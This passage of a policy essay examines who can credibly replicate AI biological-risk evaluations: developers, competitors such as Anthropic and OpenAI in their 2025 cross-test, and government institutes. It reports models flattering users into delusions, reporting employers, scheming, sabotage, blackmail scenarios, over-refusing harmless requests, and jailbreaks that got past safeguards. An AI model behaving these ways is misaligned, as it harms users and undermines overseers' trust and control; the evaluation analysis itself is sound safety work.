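OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a more reassuring summary, that another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the tests. In the research paper, that statement refers to the version released to the public, without web browsing. The comparison is like for like, since nobody had modified the other models either. But Wallace and colleagues criticise earlier studies for testing only the released version of a model, because an attacker would modify it. On one of the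 four sets, the released model also scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI had got round the other models' refusals, so they would have outscored it there regardless of its ability.

SecureBio provided a partial outside check by running four of its own tests together with OpenAI. On average, the modified gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late to be included. The outside evidence therefore supports the comparison with o3 and confirms a modest lead over one of the three competitors. OpenAI itself judged whether that lead was small enough to justify the release.

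### Anthropic's claims about DeepSeek

Anthropic made a much less detailed claim about a competitor earlier that year. In Schneider's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* (2025), an interview for the podcast ChinaTalk, Amodei said that Anthropic tests whether models can produce information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. He said that DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" because nothing blocked it from generating such information.

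That remark conflates capability with safeguards. Amodei described a test of what a model knows, but the failure he reported was that DeepSeek did not refuse. A model that answers every question may still answer poorly. Amodei gave no scores, sample size or comparison figures, so listeners could not tell how bad the answers were or how much worse DeepSeek did than the other models.

Anthropic had both a commercial and a political stake. Amodei described DeepSeek as a new competitor, and he spent much of the interview arguing for tighter American controls on AI chip exports to China, which would slow DeepSeek down. He also weakened his case by saying that he did not think current models were really dangerous in this way, though they might be later that year or the next.

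In September 2025, Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, gave some figures in written answers to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Clark (2025) explains in *Questions for the Record* that Anthropic had put 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons to R1-0528, an updated DeepSeek model released after the interview. Subject-matter experts had rated the questions as concerning. The DeepSeek model refused 4 of them, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

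If the models had been equally likely to refuse, and each answer were independent of the others, a gap that large would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time against one Claude model and 3% against the other. The difference is therefore probably real for these questions, but it is smaller than the public debate implied. By Clark's figures, the Claude models refused only about half of such requests, whereas the member of Congress who asked about DeepSeek had assumed that Claude consistently refused them.

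Clark also reported that DeepSeek's models lacked abilities that would create materially new national security risks. This deserves extra weight as another admission against Anthropic's interest, because the company was using the comparison to argue for stronger export controls. The refusal figures deserve less weight because Anthropic chose the questions and the rule for counting a refusal, and Clark published neither.

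An outside test of a later model supports the general point about weak safeguards. Pelrine's *Security Stress Test* reports that FAR.AI got past the protections of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98% to 100% of attempts in every area it tested, including biology. FAR.AI was deliberately attacking the safeguards of a different model, so its figures cannot confirm Anthropic's count. Clark asked Congress to strengthen the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation so that it could test foreign models. Confidential tests by the center could check Anthropic's claim without making the questions public.

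### Judgements about the whole field

Some reports assess many developers at once, which makes the author's interest harder to identify. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers recent models in seven areas of risk, including biological and chemical risks. The lab sorts models into green, yellow and red zones of increasing concern, and it reported that no model had crossed a red line in any area. It also reported that no model had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or automated AI research, but did not say the same of biology.

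Shanghai AI Lab also develops models, so a verdict that no model is too dangerous suits it as well as its competitors. The concern is therefore closer to shared leniency, which makes a "safe" verdict hard to trust, than to an attack on a competitor. The lab wrote the framework behind the zones with Concordia AI, which gave it some outside input on where to draw the lines, but this does not replace having an outsider repeat the tests.

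The February 2026 edition of Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes an updated assessment of five areas: cyberattacks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It no longer lists biology. The change is not evidence of bias, because a lab might drop a topic for many good reasons, including cost and the sensitivity of the results. But medical researchers worry about unpublished trials because what a company leaves out can mislead as much as what it reports, and a replicator that chooses each year which risks to cover is also free to leave things out.

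*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed earlier work and concluded that popular concerns about AI and biological risk "are not supported by the available scientific evidence". It also called for more rigorous studies. Its authors include academics and staff of Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses. Cohere would benefit if governments accepted the paper's conclusion, since that would weaken the case for compulsory tests and safeguards.

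The conclusion was about the evidence and models of 2024, and later developments have supported it only in part. Models have since outperformed most experts on virology questions, and in 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI began applying stronger biological safeguards to some models as a precaution. But Active Site's trial found no significant benefit on its main outcome, which supports the authors' complaint that written tests reveal too little about real laboratory work. Their possible conflict of interest matters less than Anthropic's in the DeepSeek case, because much of the evidence they discuss is public and readers can check whether they summarized it fairly.

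### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Drug companies work under controls that AI developers mostly lack. Regulators examine company-funded trials closely, and 86.3% of those in Flacco and colleagues' sample appeared in a public registry. Neither Wallace and colleagues nor Clark cites a public plan that readers could compare with the results. Sponsorship bias persisted in medicine despite these controls, so it could be worse without them.

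Publishing a statistical plan may not be enough to prevent bias either. Among the heavily cited trials from 2019 to 2022, results favoured the sponsor in 89.3% of those with an available plan and 87.7% of those without one. A plan can hold a company to the dose and endpoint it chose, even if those choices were unfair.

Drug trials measure what happens to patients, and doctors can later see whether a medicine works in practice, but an evaluation of biological risk has to rely on stand-ins such as written questions or harmless laboratory tasks. Years without an attack would not show that a reassuring result was correct, because attacks might be rare anyway.

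The figures from medicine do not apply directly to AI. A drug company nearly always wants its own product to win, whereas an AI developer may prefer a competitor's model to look dangerous, weak or no safer than its own. Medical researchers could also detect a moderate bias because they had thousands of trials to compare. There are only a few AI cases, so readers have to examine the choices behind each one.

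Most of those choices come at the design stage, so the evidence from medicine is a better guide to companies' own tests of competitors' models than to strict replication. A company that reuses the developer's questions, elicitation and scoring has much less room to favour itself, although it still decides how to describe the result. It can run open-weight models such as gpt-oss or DeepSeek's R1 without the developer's permission. Getting the questions is harder, because testers have good reason to keep questions about biological weapons secret.

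## Peer companies as replicators and the terms of reciprocity

Most leading models run only on their developers' servers, so a company that wants to repeat a competitor's biological risk evaluation needs the competitor's help. The competitor is more likely to help under a reciprocal arrangement, in which each company tests the other's models on matching terms. The closest precedent is an exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2025. The companies didn't replicate any evaluations and barely covered biology, but the exchange shows how two direct competitors behaved while testing each other's models.

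### The exchange of summer 2025

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own internal tests on the other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's results, and OpenAI (2025) released a parallel report. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company compared the results with those of its own models.

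Anthropic and OpenAI both worked with public models through the public API, the paid interface for outside developers, and each relaxed some external filters that would have blocked the tests. Anthropic could not read the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, and it left out o3-pro because Anthropic's tools did not work with that model. The companies showed each other their results before publication to reduce the risk of serious misunderstandings.

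The tests measured alignment, meaning how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. Anthropic looked at flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse and the ability to evade oversight. OpenAI looked at conflicting instructions, invented facts, deceptive scheming and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. Both companies said they were not making exact comparisons, because each knew its own models better and had more access to them.

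Anthropic automated most of its work. A version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals played the user and invented the situations, starting from 250 prompts that Bowman and colleagues call fairly arbitrary. Claude also scored the conversations, about 1,000 of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. The conversations did not identify the model being scored, except when a model named itself. This protects against favouritism, although a Claude judge may still give higher scores to answers written in Claude's style.

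### What each company reported about the other

Anthropic's main finding, that o3 and o4-mini were "aligned as well or better than our own models overall", went against its own interest. Every model except o3 had some trouble with flattery, and the worst cases, in which a model encouraged a user's apparent delusions, were especially common in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4 was also somewhat more likely than the other models to report its supposed employer to outsiders.

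Other findings were favorable to Anthropic. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests, and a simple direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but took more persuading. o3 was the most likely to refuse harmless requests, scoring high on this in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The headline is slightly more favourable to o4-mini, a competitor's model, than the details are. Further down, Bowman and colleagues group it with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse than Claude on many measures, including cooperation with misuse.

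OpenAI's results were similarly mixed. Claude was best at sticking to its original instructions when a user tried to talk it out of them, slightly ahead of o3. It also invented far fewer facts than o3 and o4-mini, but did so by refusing to answer up to 70% of the questions. On the scheming tests, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best, while o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on did poorly.

The jailbreak test is the best evidence of good faith in either report. OpenAI disguised 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways each and used an automatic grader to score the answers. Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff then read many of the failures and concluded that most of the gap came from the grader. In one example, a landlord asks how to hide his discrimination against tenants. Claude Opus 4 replied with lawful criteria for choosing tenants and a reminder of the Fair Housing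 Act. The grader marked this as a failure because Claude did not refuse bluntly.

Outsiders would have struggled to find that error, and leaving it in would have helped OpenAI. But OpenAI begins its summary of the jailbreak tests by stating that Claude did less well and gives the correction last, so a hurried reader would get the version that favors OpenAI.

Both companies disclosed choices that biased their tests, often in the competitor's favor. The last column of this table is inferred from those disclosures.

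| Tester | Choice | Probably favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ran tools through a text format built for Claude | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Lost the models' hidden reasoning between turns | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Wrote blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Reused prompts that testers had found by attacking OpenAI's models | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Developed scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models | Anthropic |
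| OpenAI | Left out a type of instruction that helps its models and that Claude lacks | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Used a grader that misread Claude's answers more often | OpenAI |

A company designs its internal tests to find its own models' faults, so those tests can make a competitor's models look better than they are if their faults are different. But its engineers tune its software to its own models, which can make a competitor's models perform worse. Anthropic's text format caused GPT-4o and o3 to make clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all conversations. Claude did much better than OpenAI's models in a test of covert sabotage and so looked more dangerous, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to their own set-up.

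A strict replication avoids the first problem because it reuses the developer's own test, but the second problem remains. A competitor's engineers would use tools built for another model, and the kind of clumsiness that reduced o3's tool use could make a biologically capable model look harmless.

### How little of it concerned biology

Only one of Anthropic's main scores concerned weapons of mass violence, and it combined terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The score measured willingness rather than ability, and Claude, rather than a biologist, assigned it. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had cooperated with requests to design biological weapons. Readers could easily mistake this evidence of willingness for a finding about ability.

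Anthropic also ran a second automated tester, based on Claude Sonnet 4, 50 times on each of the six models to look for bad behaviour. In every model it mainly found prompts that drew out harmful help, including help with biological weapons. On this test o3 did no better than the Claude models, so the favourable verdict on o3 depended partly on which tester's results a reader looked at.

In a replication, OpenAI could have repeated the biological tests that led Anthropic to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic could have repeated OpenAI's biological tests of o3.

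The exchange also came late. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, between the testing and the publication, so the harshest criticism applied to models OpenAI was already replacing. OpenAI's report described GPT-5's improvements, and Anthropic mentioned progress in Claude Opus 4.1. A biological replication on the same timetable could still expose bad methods, but it would come too late to influence the model's release.

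### Access that a competitor can withdraw

On 1 August 2025, after the tests and before the reports, Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic had found OpenAI engineers using its coding tool, Claude Code, to test GPT-5. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from reverse-engineering its models or using them to develop competing products, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

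OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and safety-related prompts, including some about self-harm and defamation. Its chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, called such testing standard in the industry and noted that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* quotes her reply from *WIRED* and a promise from Anthropic's spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, that OpenAI would keep access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations".

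That exception depends on the tester's purpose, which the developer cannot see. A prompt about self-harm can reveal a weakness in Claude and also help OpenAI improve its own model. Similarly, a company that asks a competitor's model to diagnose a failed biology experiment is testing the model's safety and also learning how useful it would be for drug research. Under ordinary terms of service, the company whose model is being tested decides whether this counts as safety testing or competitive research.

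Nothing suggests that Anthropic revoked access to escape criticism. It later published a report that praised o3, and OpenAI's critical findings about Claude appeared on schedule. But the dispute shows that a replicator can lose access partway through a study for unrelated reasons. An eight-week uplift trial like Active Site's would be much more likely to be interrupted this way than a question set that takes an afternoon.

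A replication agreement needs its own terms. It should name the models and the tests, and guarantee access until publication even if the companies have an unrelated dispute. It should let the replicator publish unwelcome results but forbid the replicator from training its own models on the tested models' answers. A developer could also add a reciprocal clause to its standard terms, letting anyone publish tests of its models if they allow the same in return and disclose enough for others to repeat the tests. Smaller companies could then take part without negotiating.

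### The agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic nearly signed

After the 2025 exchange, Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, hoped joint testing would become regular, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*. Neither company has published a second round, but The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* revealed in September 2026 that they had discussed a more formal arrangement that year.

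*报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in 2026 to look for vulnerabilities and possible dangers in each other's models. The proposal would have given each company API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and each promised not to retain the other's data.

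Accounts differ on whether the companies were still negotiating. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* says they were, and Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, adds that the details might change. But Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, writes that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. He relies on another outlet's summary of the reporting, though the word "neared" in the original headline fits his version better.

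Even a signed agreement on these terms would have been a poor basis for replicating biological tests. Without access to unreleased models, neither company could have checked a result before the other's launch. The promise about data could also have caused trouble if it covered the models' answers, because a replicator that had to delete them could report a score but could not later show how it was reached. The re-analysis of Active Site's trial relied on saved conversations and notebooks to find its most important error.

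Ehsan suggests two reasons a company might refuse such testing even if it believes in it. A competitor would immediately learn the model's weaknesses, while everyone would share the safety benefit. The competitor could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice known as distillation. These are reasonable guesses, but Ehsan, who writes for an investment site, offers no evidence that either concern ended the talks.

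Elon Musk also argues that if a company releases a model after a competitor has warned about it in writing, the warning becomes evidence in any later lawsuit. He has said that the liability "would be enormous", and he regards this as an advantage because it would make warnings hard to ignore. But it also gives companies a reason not to volunteer, since the first to join would collect written warnings that it might have to explain later, while companies that stayed out would have none. Compulsory testing would remove that difference.

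Musk had proposed something broader in September 2026. According to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, he wanted xAI (his own company), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies to let competitors test their models before release. He compared this to having competitors mark your homework instead of marking it yourself. He said the other companies had not agreed.

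Since then the largest developers have put more effort into working with third parties than into testing one another. In November 2026 OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first group of outside assessors with deep access to its systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. None of the four is a competing developer of frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are also all supporting a new British laboratory that will work on detecting biological threats and speeding up vaccines, according to Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*. The three companies are evidently willing to cooperate on biological risk when the work does not involve evaluating each other.

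### How the threat of a reply can produce fairness or silence

Reciprocity changes a tester's incentives because the company it tests will later test it. Suppose two companies test each other's models at every major release. To use invented numbers, a company that writes an unfairly harsh report gains 3 points, mostly in customers, and its competitor loses 5. If the companies will never test each other again, each does best by being unfair.

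Now suppose that after each round there is an 80% chance of another, so there are four more rounds on average. A company that publishes an unfair report gains 3 points at once. If the competitor responds in kind and the hostility continues, each company gains 3 and loses 5 in every later round, a net loss of 2. Over four rounds the first company loses 8 points, so the unfair report leaves it 5 points worse off. If the chance of another round is only 50%, it can expect just one more and comes out 1 point ahead. The threat of retaliation deters an unfair report only when another round is more than 60% likely.

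An accurate report of a real fault can also make the competitor lose 5 points, and the competitor can retaliate against that too. Suppose both models have a serious fault in every round. Two honest companies would each lose 2 points a round, while two companies that overlooked the faults would lose nothing. The threat of retaliation that prevents unfair reports would then prevent honest ones as well. The companies would not even have to discuss it, since each could notice that its last mild report was followed by a mild one in return.

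Outside checks can break this silence. Suppose an independent tester retests some of the models, and a company caught overlooking a fault loses 10 points of reputation. If there is an 80% chance of another round each time, a company that breaks the silence loses 5 points over the current round and the expected four that follow. If the tester retests one model in ten, a company that stays silent loses an average of 1 point a round, or 5 points over the same period, so honesty is the better choice at any higher rate of retesting. The real figures are unknown, but the example suggests that fairly rare checks could be enough if being caught badly damages a company's reputation.

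Because many of the questions in biological testing are secret, outsiders can seldom tell a lenient report from an accurate one. Leniency should be less of a danger where an independent body holds the same questions and can rerun the tests, or where each company commits to its verdict before it sees the other's.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged results before publishing them. This was a sensible way to catch honest mistakes, which a company might otherwise take for attacks and retaliate against. But it also gave each company a chance to soften its report after seeing what the other had written about it. It would be safer for both companies to deposit their draft verdicts with a third party before exchanging them, and then to publish any changes they make.

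The 2025 reports are not obviously lenient. Anthropic published redacted examples of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o giving dangerous help, less than four weeks after it had cut off OpenAI's access. But two companies that wanted to go easy on each other could have written much the same reports, praising the competitor's best model and criticizing the ones it was about to retire. A single round cannot establish whether the companies were lenient. A later round in which one company found a serious fault in the other's newest model, shortly before a release, would be a much better test.

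### Unequal partners and companies outside the pact

The threat of retaliation also depends on both companies having about as much to lose. A small developer with few customers might lose only 1 point from a harsh report instead of 5. It would then gain 2 points in every round of mutual hostility, so the threat would not deter it. The large company would know this and might refuse to take part, or might offer the small one money or computing power that it could later withdraw. Such an offer would make the small company a less independent tester.

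Access can be unequal as well. The developer of an open-weight model can't secure fair treatment by threatening to withhold access. DeepSeek was in this position when Anthropic publicly criticised its models. OpenAI pointed to a different imbalance in August 2025, when it had lost access to Anthropic's API but Anthropic could use OpenAI's freely.

A member of a pact can show how rigorous it is by criticising companies outside the pact, which have no agreed way to reply, while it goes easy on its partner. Readers could detect this if each member had to run the same tests on its partner and on several outsiders, and publish all the results together. A company that found serious faults only in outsiders' models would need to explain why.

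Ehsan raises the related worry that two dominant companies could certify each other, which would make it harder for new companies to enter the market but wouldn't make anyone much safer. This may soon be a practical question, because OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the body is modelled on FINRA, the industry-run organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight.

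A body with enough members could weaken both retaliation and leniency by assigning testers at random. If Google tests OpenAI, OpenAI tests Anthropic and Anthropic tests Google, OpenAI cannot use its own next report to punish Google for a harsh report or reward it for a lenient one. This would not help with findings that every member would rather avoid, such as evidence that current models in general give novices substantial help. Someone outside the industry has to be able to test for those.

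### The precedent of accounting firms

American accountants tried peer review on a much larger scale. Before 2002, firms that audited public companies had another accounting firm review their work every three years, and the firm under review usually chose the reviewer. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review around the time that Enron, an energy company that Andersen audited, collapsed in a major accounting scandal. Many people took this as proof that the big firms were protecting one another.

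The wider evidence is more favorable to peer review. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The Credibility of Self-Regulation*, found that audit firms gained clients after clean reviews and lost them after critical ones. Clients apparently considered the reviews informative about quality. But most audit firms are small, so an average across all of them is weak evidence of how the few largest treated each other. Frontier AI developers are more like the largest firms, because each can expect to deal with the same competitors for years.

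After Enron, Congress replaced peer review of firms that audit public companies with inspections by an independent board. *Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that clients did not treat the board's reports as a useful sign of a firm's quality, although they had paid attention to the old peer reviews. This may be partly because the board, though more independent than the peer reviewers, publishes less of what clients want to know. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm corrects them within a year.

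Secrecy would disadvantage biological replications equally, whoever carries them out. Companies that agree to test each other could limit the damage by deciding beforehand what each must publish, whatever the result. They should publish at least the verdict, the number of questions or participants behind it, and whether the replicator had all the access it asked for.

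## Government institutes as replicators

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models but have none of their own to sell, so a harsh report on OpenAI wouldn't win them customers. OpenAI also can't respond by testing a model of theirs, so retaliation and mutual leniency are less likely than in a pact between companies. But both institutes need the companies' goodwill and answer to politicians.

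AISI has operated since 2023. The British government changed the "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025 to stress threats such as chemical and biological weapons, according to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*. CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

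### What an institute can do that a competitor cannot

Testing a model for biological risk requires judging whether its answers would help an attacker, and some of the knowledge needed for that is secret. Government testers can consult people who have it. AISI works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the British defence ministry's research organisation. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings and let specialists from other agencies take part. However, outsiders cannot check a classified judgement.

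Developers also give institutes versions of their models that they would hesitate to give a competitor. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers had often supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed. In contrast, the agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic nearly signed excluded unreleased models.

An institute with access to several companies' models can apply one method to all of them. In the 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic, some of the differences in results came from tools that each company had built around its own models. An institute has no model of its own to favour, but if it has mostly tested Claude and GPT, its tools may still suit those models best.

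### Two neutral teams and one model

In late 2024 the two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release on 5 December. They ran separate tests and compared o1 with four earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This table gives the main scores from US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

| Institute | Tasks | o1 | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 40 public cybersecurity challenges | 45% | 35% |
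| UK | Apprentice-level challenges from a set of 47, most of them private | 36% | 46% |
| US | Improving machine-learning models | 48% | 49% |
| UK | Software engineering | 50% | 67% |
| UK | General reasoning | 57% | 58% |

In cybersecurity, o1 scored ten percentage points above the best earlier model in the American test and ten below it in the British one. In the American test, o1 solved 18 tasks and the earlier model solved 14. Three of o1's 18 were cryptography problems that no other model solved, and without them it would have led by one task. The institutes warned that smaller differences might fall within the margin of error.

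Neither institute had a commercial reason to prefer its own figure. If OpenAI had published the American figure and a competitor had published the British one, many readers would have assumed that one of them was biased, even though different tasks and some luck could explain the whole difference between the figures.

The institutes' biological results cannot be compared in this way because AISI did not publish its own. The American team, with help from experts at the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security, gave o1 multiple-choice questions about biology research. The model did about as well as the best earlier models, and its scores rose when it had access to bioinformatics software. The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover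 from errors. They made no claims about other versions.

OpenAI saw the findings before the release, but the public had to wait until 18 December.

More governments now cooperate on testing. The United States and nine other governments share evaluation methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. The article, by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, calls for close partners to make joint assessments a standing practice.

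Shared methods make results easier to compare but make agreement less informative, because two teams with the same questions and scoring software can make the same mistake. A joint report may not show whether the teams initially agreed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives one set of results for a Chinese model, without separate British and American scores.

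Two government institutes could run the same private biology questions separately and record their results before comparing them. They could then publish the size of the difference without revealing any questions. Readers would know how much two neutral teams' results tend to differ, and could judge whether a competitor's result was suspiciously far from the original.

### Voluntary testing in 2026

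Biology is part of CAISI's regular work. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes CAISI's agreements with major developers as focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026. All of these agreements are voluntary.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a second route for government access to models before release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that officials must set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and decide what level of capability makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or approval.

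Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later rescinded, was stricter than Trump's in that it required developers of the largest models to notify the government before training and to share the results of their safety tests. But it did not encourage them to share the models before selling them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. A replicator can do more with a model than with its developer's account of it, so Trump's order could be more useful if companies share their models.

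The order is poorly suited to biology. Because the threshold depends on cyber capabilities, a model that was dangerous in biology but ordinary at hacking might never meet it. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order also gives a classified role to the National Security Agency, which specialises in intercepting communications and protecting computer systems. Thirty days is too short for an uplift study like Active Site's, although it is ample time for a set of questions.

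The White House finished the voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not check whether it covered biology.

Congress would probably have to act before anyone could force a company to submit a model. A commentator quoted by SecureWorld saw no obvious basis for such a requirement in existing national security law. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI jointly called for laws to stop people from using AI to create biological weapons. Such laws would not necessarily give CAISI the right to test models. The Frontier Act, a bill introduced in July, would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies would then have much more to lose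 from an unfavorable finding.

AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, but it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI has about $15 million this year, and a single trial on the scale of Active Site's would cost about an eighth of that.

### What the institutes have at stake

An institute that offends a company may not get its next model, and this need for access is the interest most likely to affect a replication. AISI's test of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows that the institute is willing to report problems but has limited power. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that got around OpenAI's cyber safeguards in general. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and it released the model even though AISI had been unable to test the final version properly (Transformer,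 *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, 2026).

AISI did not hide the fault to protect its access, but the public still had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. A biological replication could also confirm a problem without confirming that the remedy works, so an access agreement should include a retest.

Institutes also have little power to make companies respond. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, 2026) examined 449 reports by government institutes, academics and independent evaluators. It identified 179 findings of significant risk and found no specific, proportionate and public response from the company to 154 of them (86%). Companies may have fixed some of these faults without announcing it, so the true rate of inaction is probably lower. But if a company can ignore a finding with few consequences, an institute may be tempted to soften its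 reports to keep the company listening.

Governments also want AI companies to invest. Britain announced AISI's new name alongside a partnership with Anthropic to pursue AI's economic opportunities. The partnership belonged to a different government unit, but the same minister presented both. Some members of the U.S. Congress have considered moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is economic growth. A finding that delayed an important American or British product would be awkward for either government.

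CAISI's recent history shows how directly politicians can intervene. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss just made the case for export controls* reports that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a web page about CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

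How officials handle test results is a greater risk than tampering, and nothing in this record shows that anyone altered a result. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos model shortly before the government imposed export controls on it, but the evaluation seems to have had little influence on that decision. If officials can withhold or ignore findings, readers will see only the ones that suit the administration, even if the science is good.

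Many of the best testers have worked for AI developers. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models. People also move from government to developers. Matt Clifford, formerly the British Prime Minister's AI adviser, now leads international affairs at Anthropic, according to *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026). A tester might go easy on a former or future employer, or be harsh on a company they left on bad terms.

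Barring all such people would leave the institutes short of expertise. Christiano could stay out of the final judgement on an OpenAI model and still advise on how to get the best performance out of it. The institutes could also publish the recent employers of everyone who signs off a replication. Job offers from the tested company during the work are harder to deal with, because they can be kept secret.

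Institutes also have to look useful. Transformer compares AISI favourably with CAISI because documents published by OpenAI and Anthropic list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. That is reasonable evidence of skill, but judging institutes by the number of vulnerabilities they find rewards them for finding faults that a developer can fix. A replication that confirmed a developer's biological result would not raise that number and would give a minister little to announce. An institute with limited staff could easily decide that confirming old results was a poor use of its time, even though the public may need this work most.

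### Chinese models and American testers

America's AI Action Plan, a Trump administration policy document, directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI has published several such assessments. They are a fair test of its neutrality because the US government has an obvious stake in the results. But officials' interests conflict, since those who want to praise American technology benefit when Chinese models look weak, while those who want to restrict Chinese models benefit when the models look dangerous.

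| Models | Published | Biology | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | None among the announced findings | Behind American models in performance, cost and security |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | No misuse test | Most capable Chinese model so far, still behind the American leaders |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Only within general science questions | About eight months behind |
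| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Willingness to answer sensitive questions | Answered more than American models did |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | None | Well behind in cyber, ahead of GLM-5.2 |

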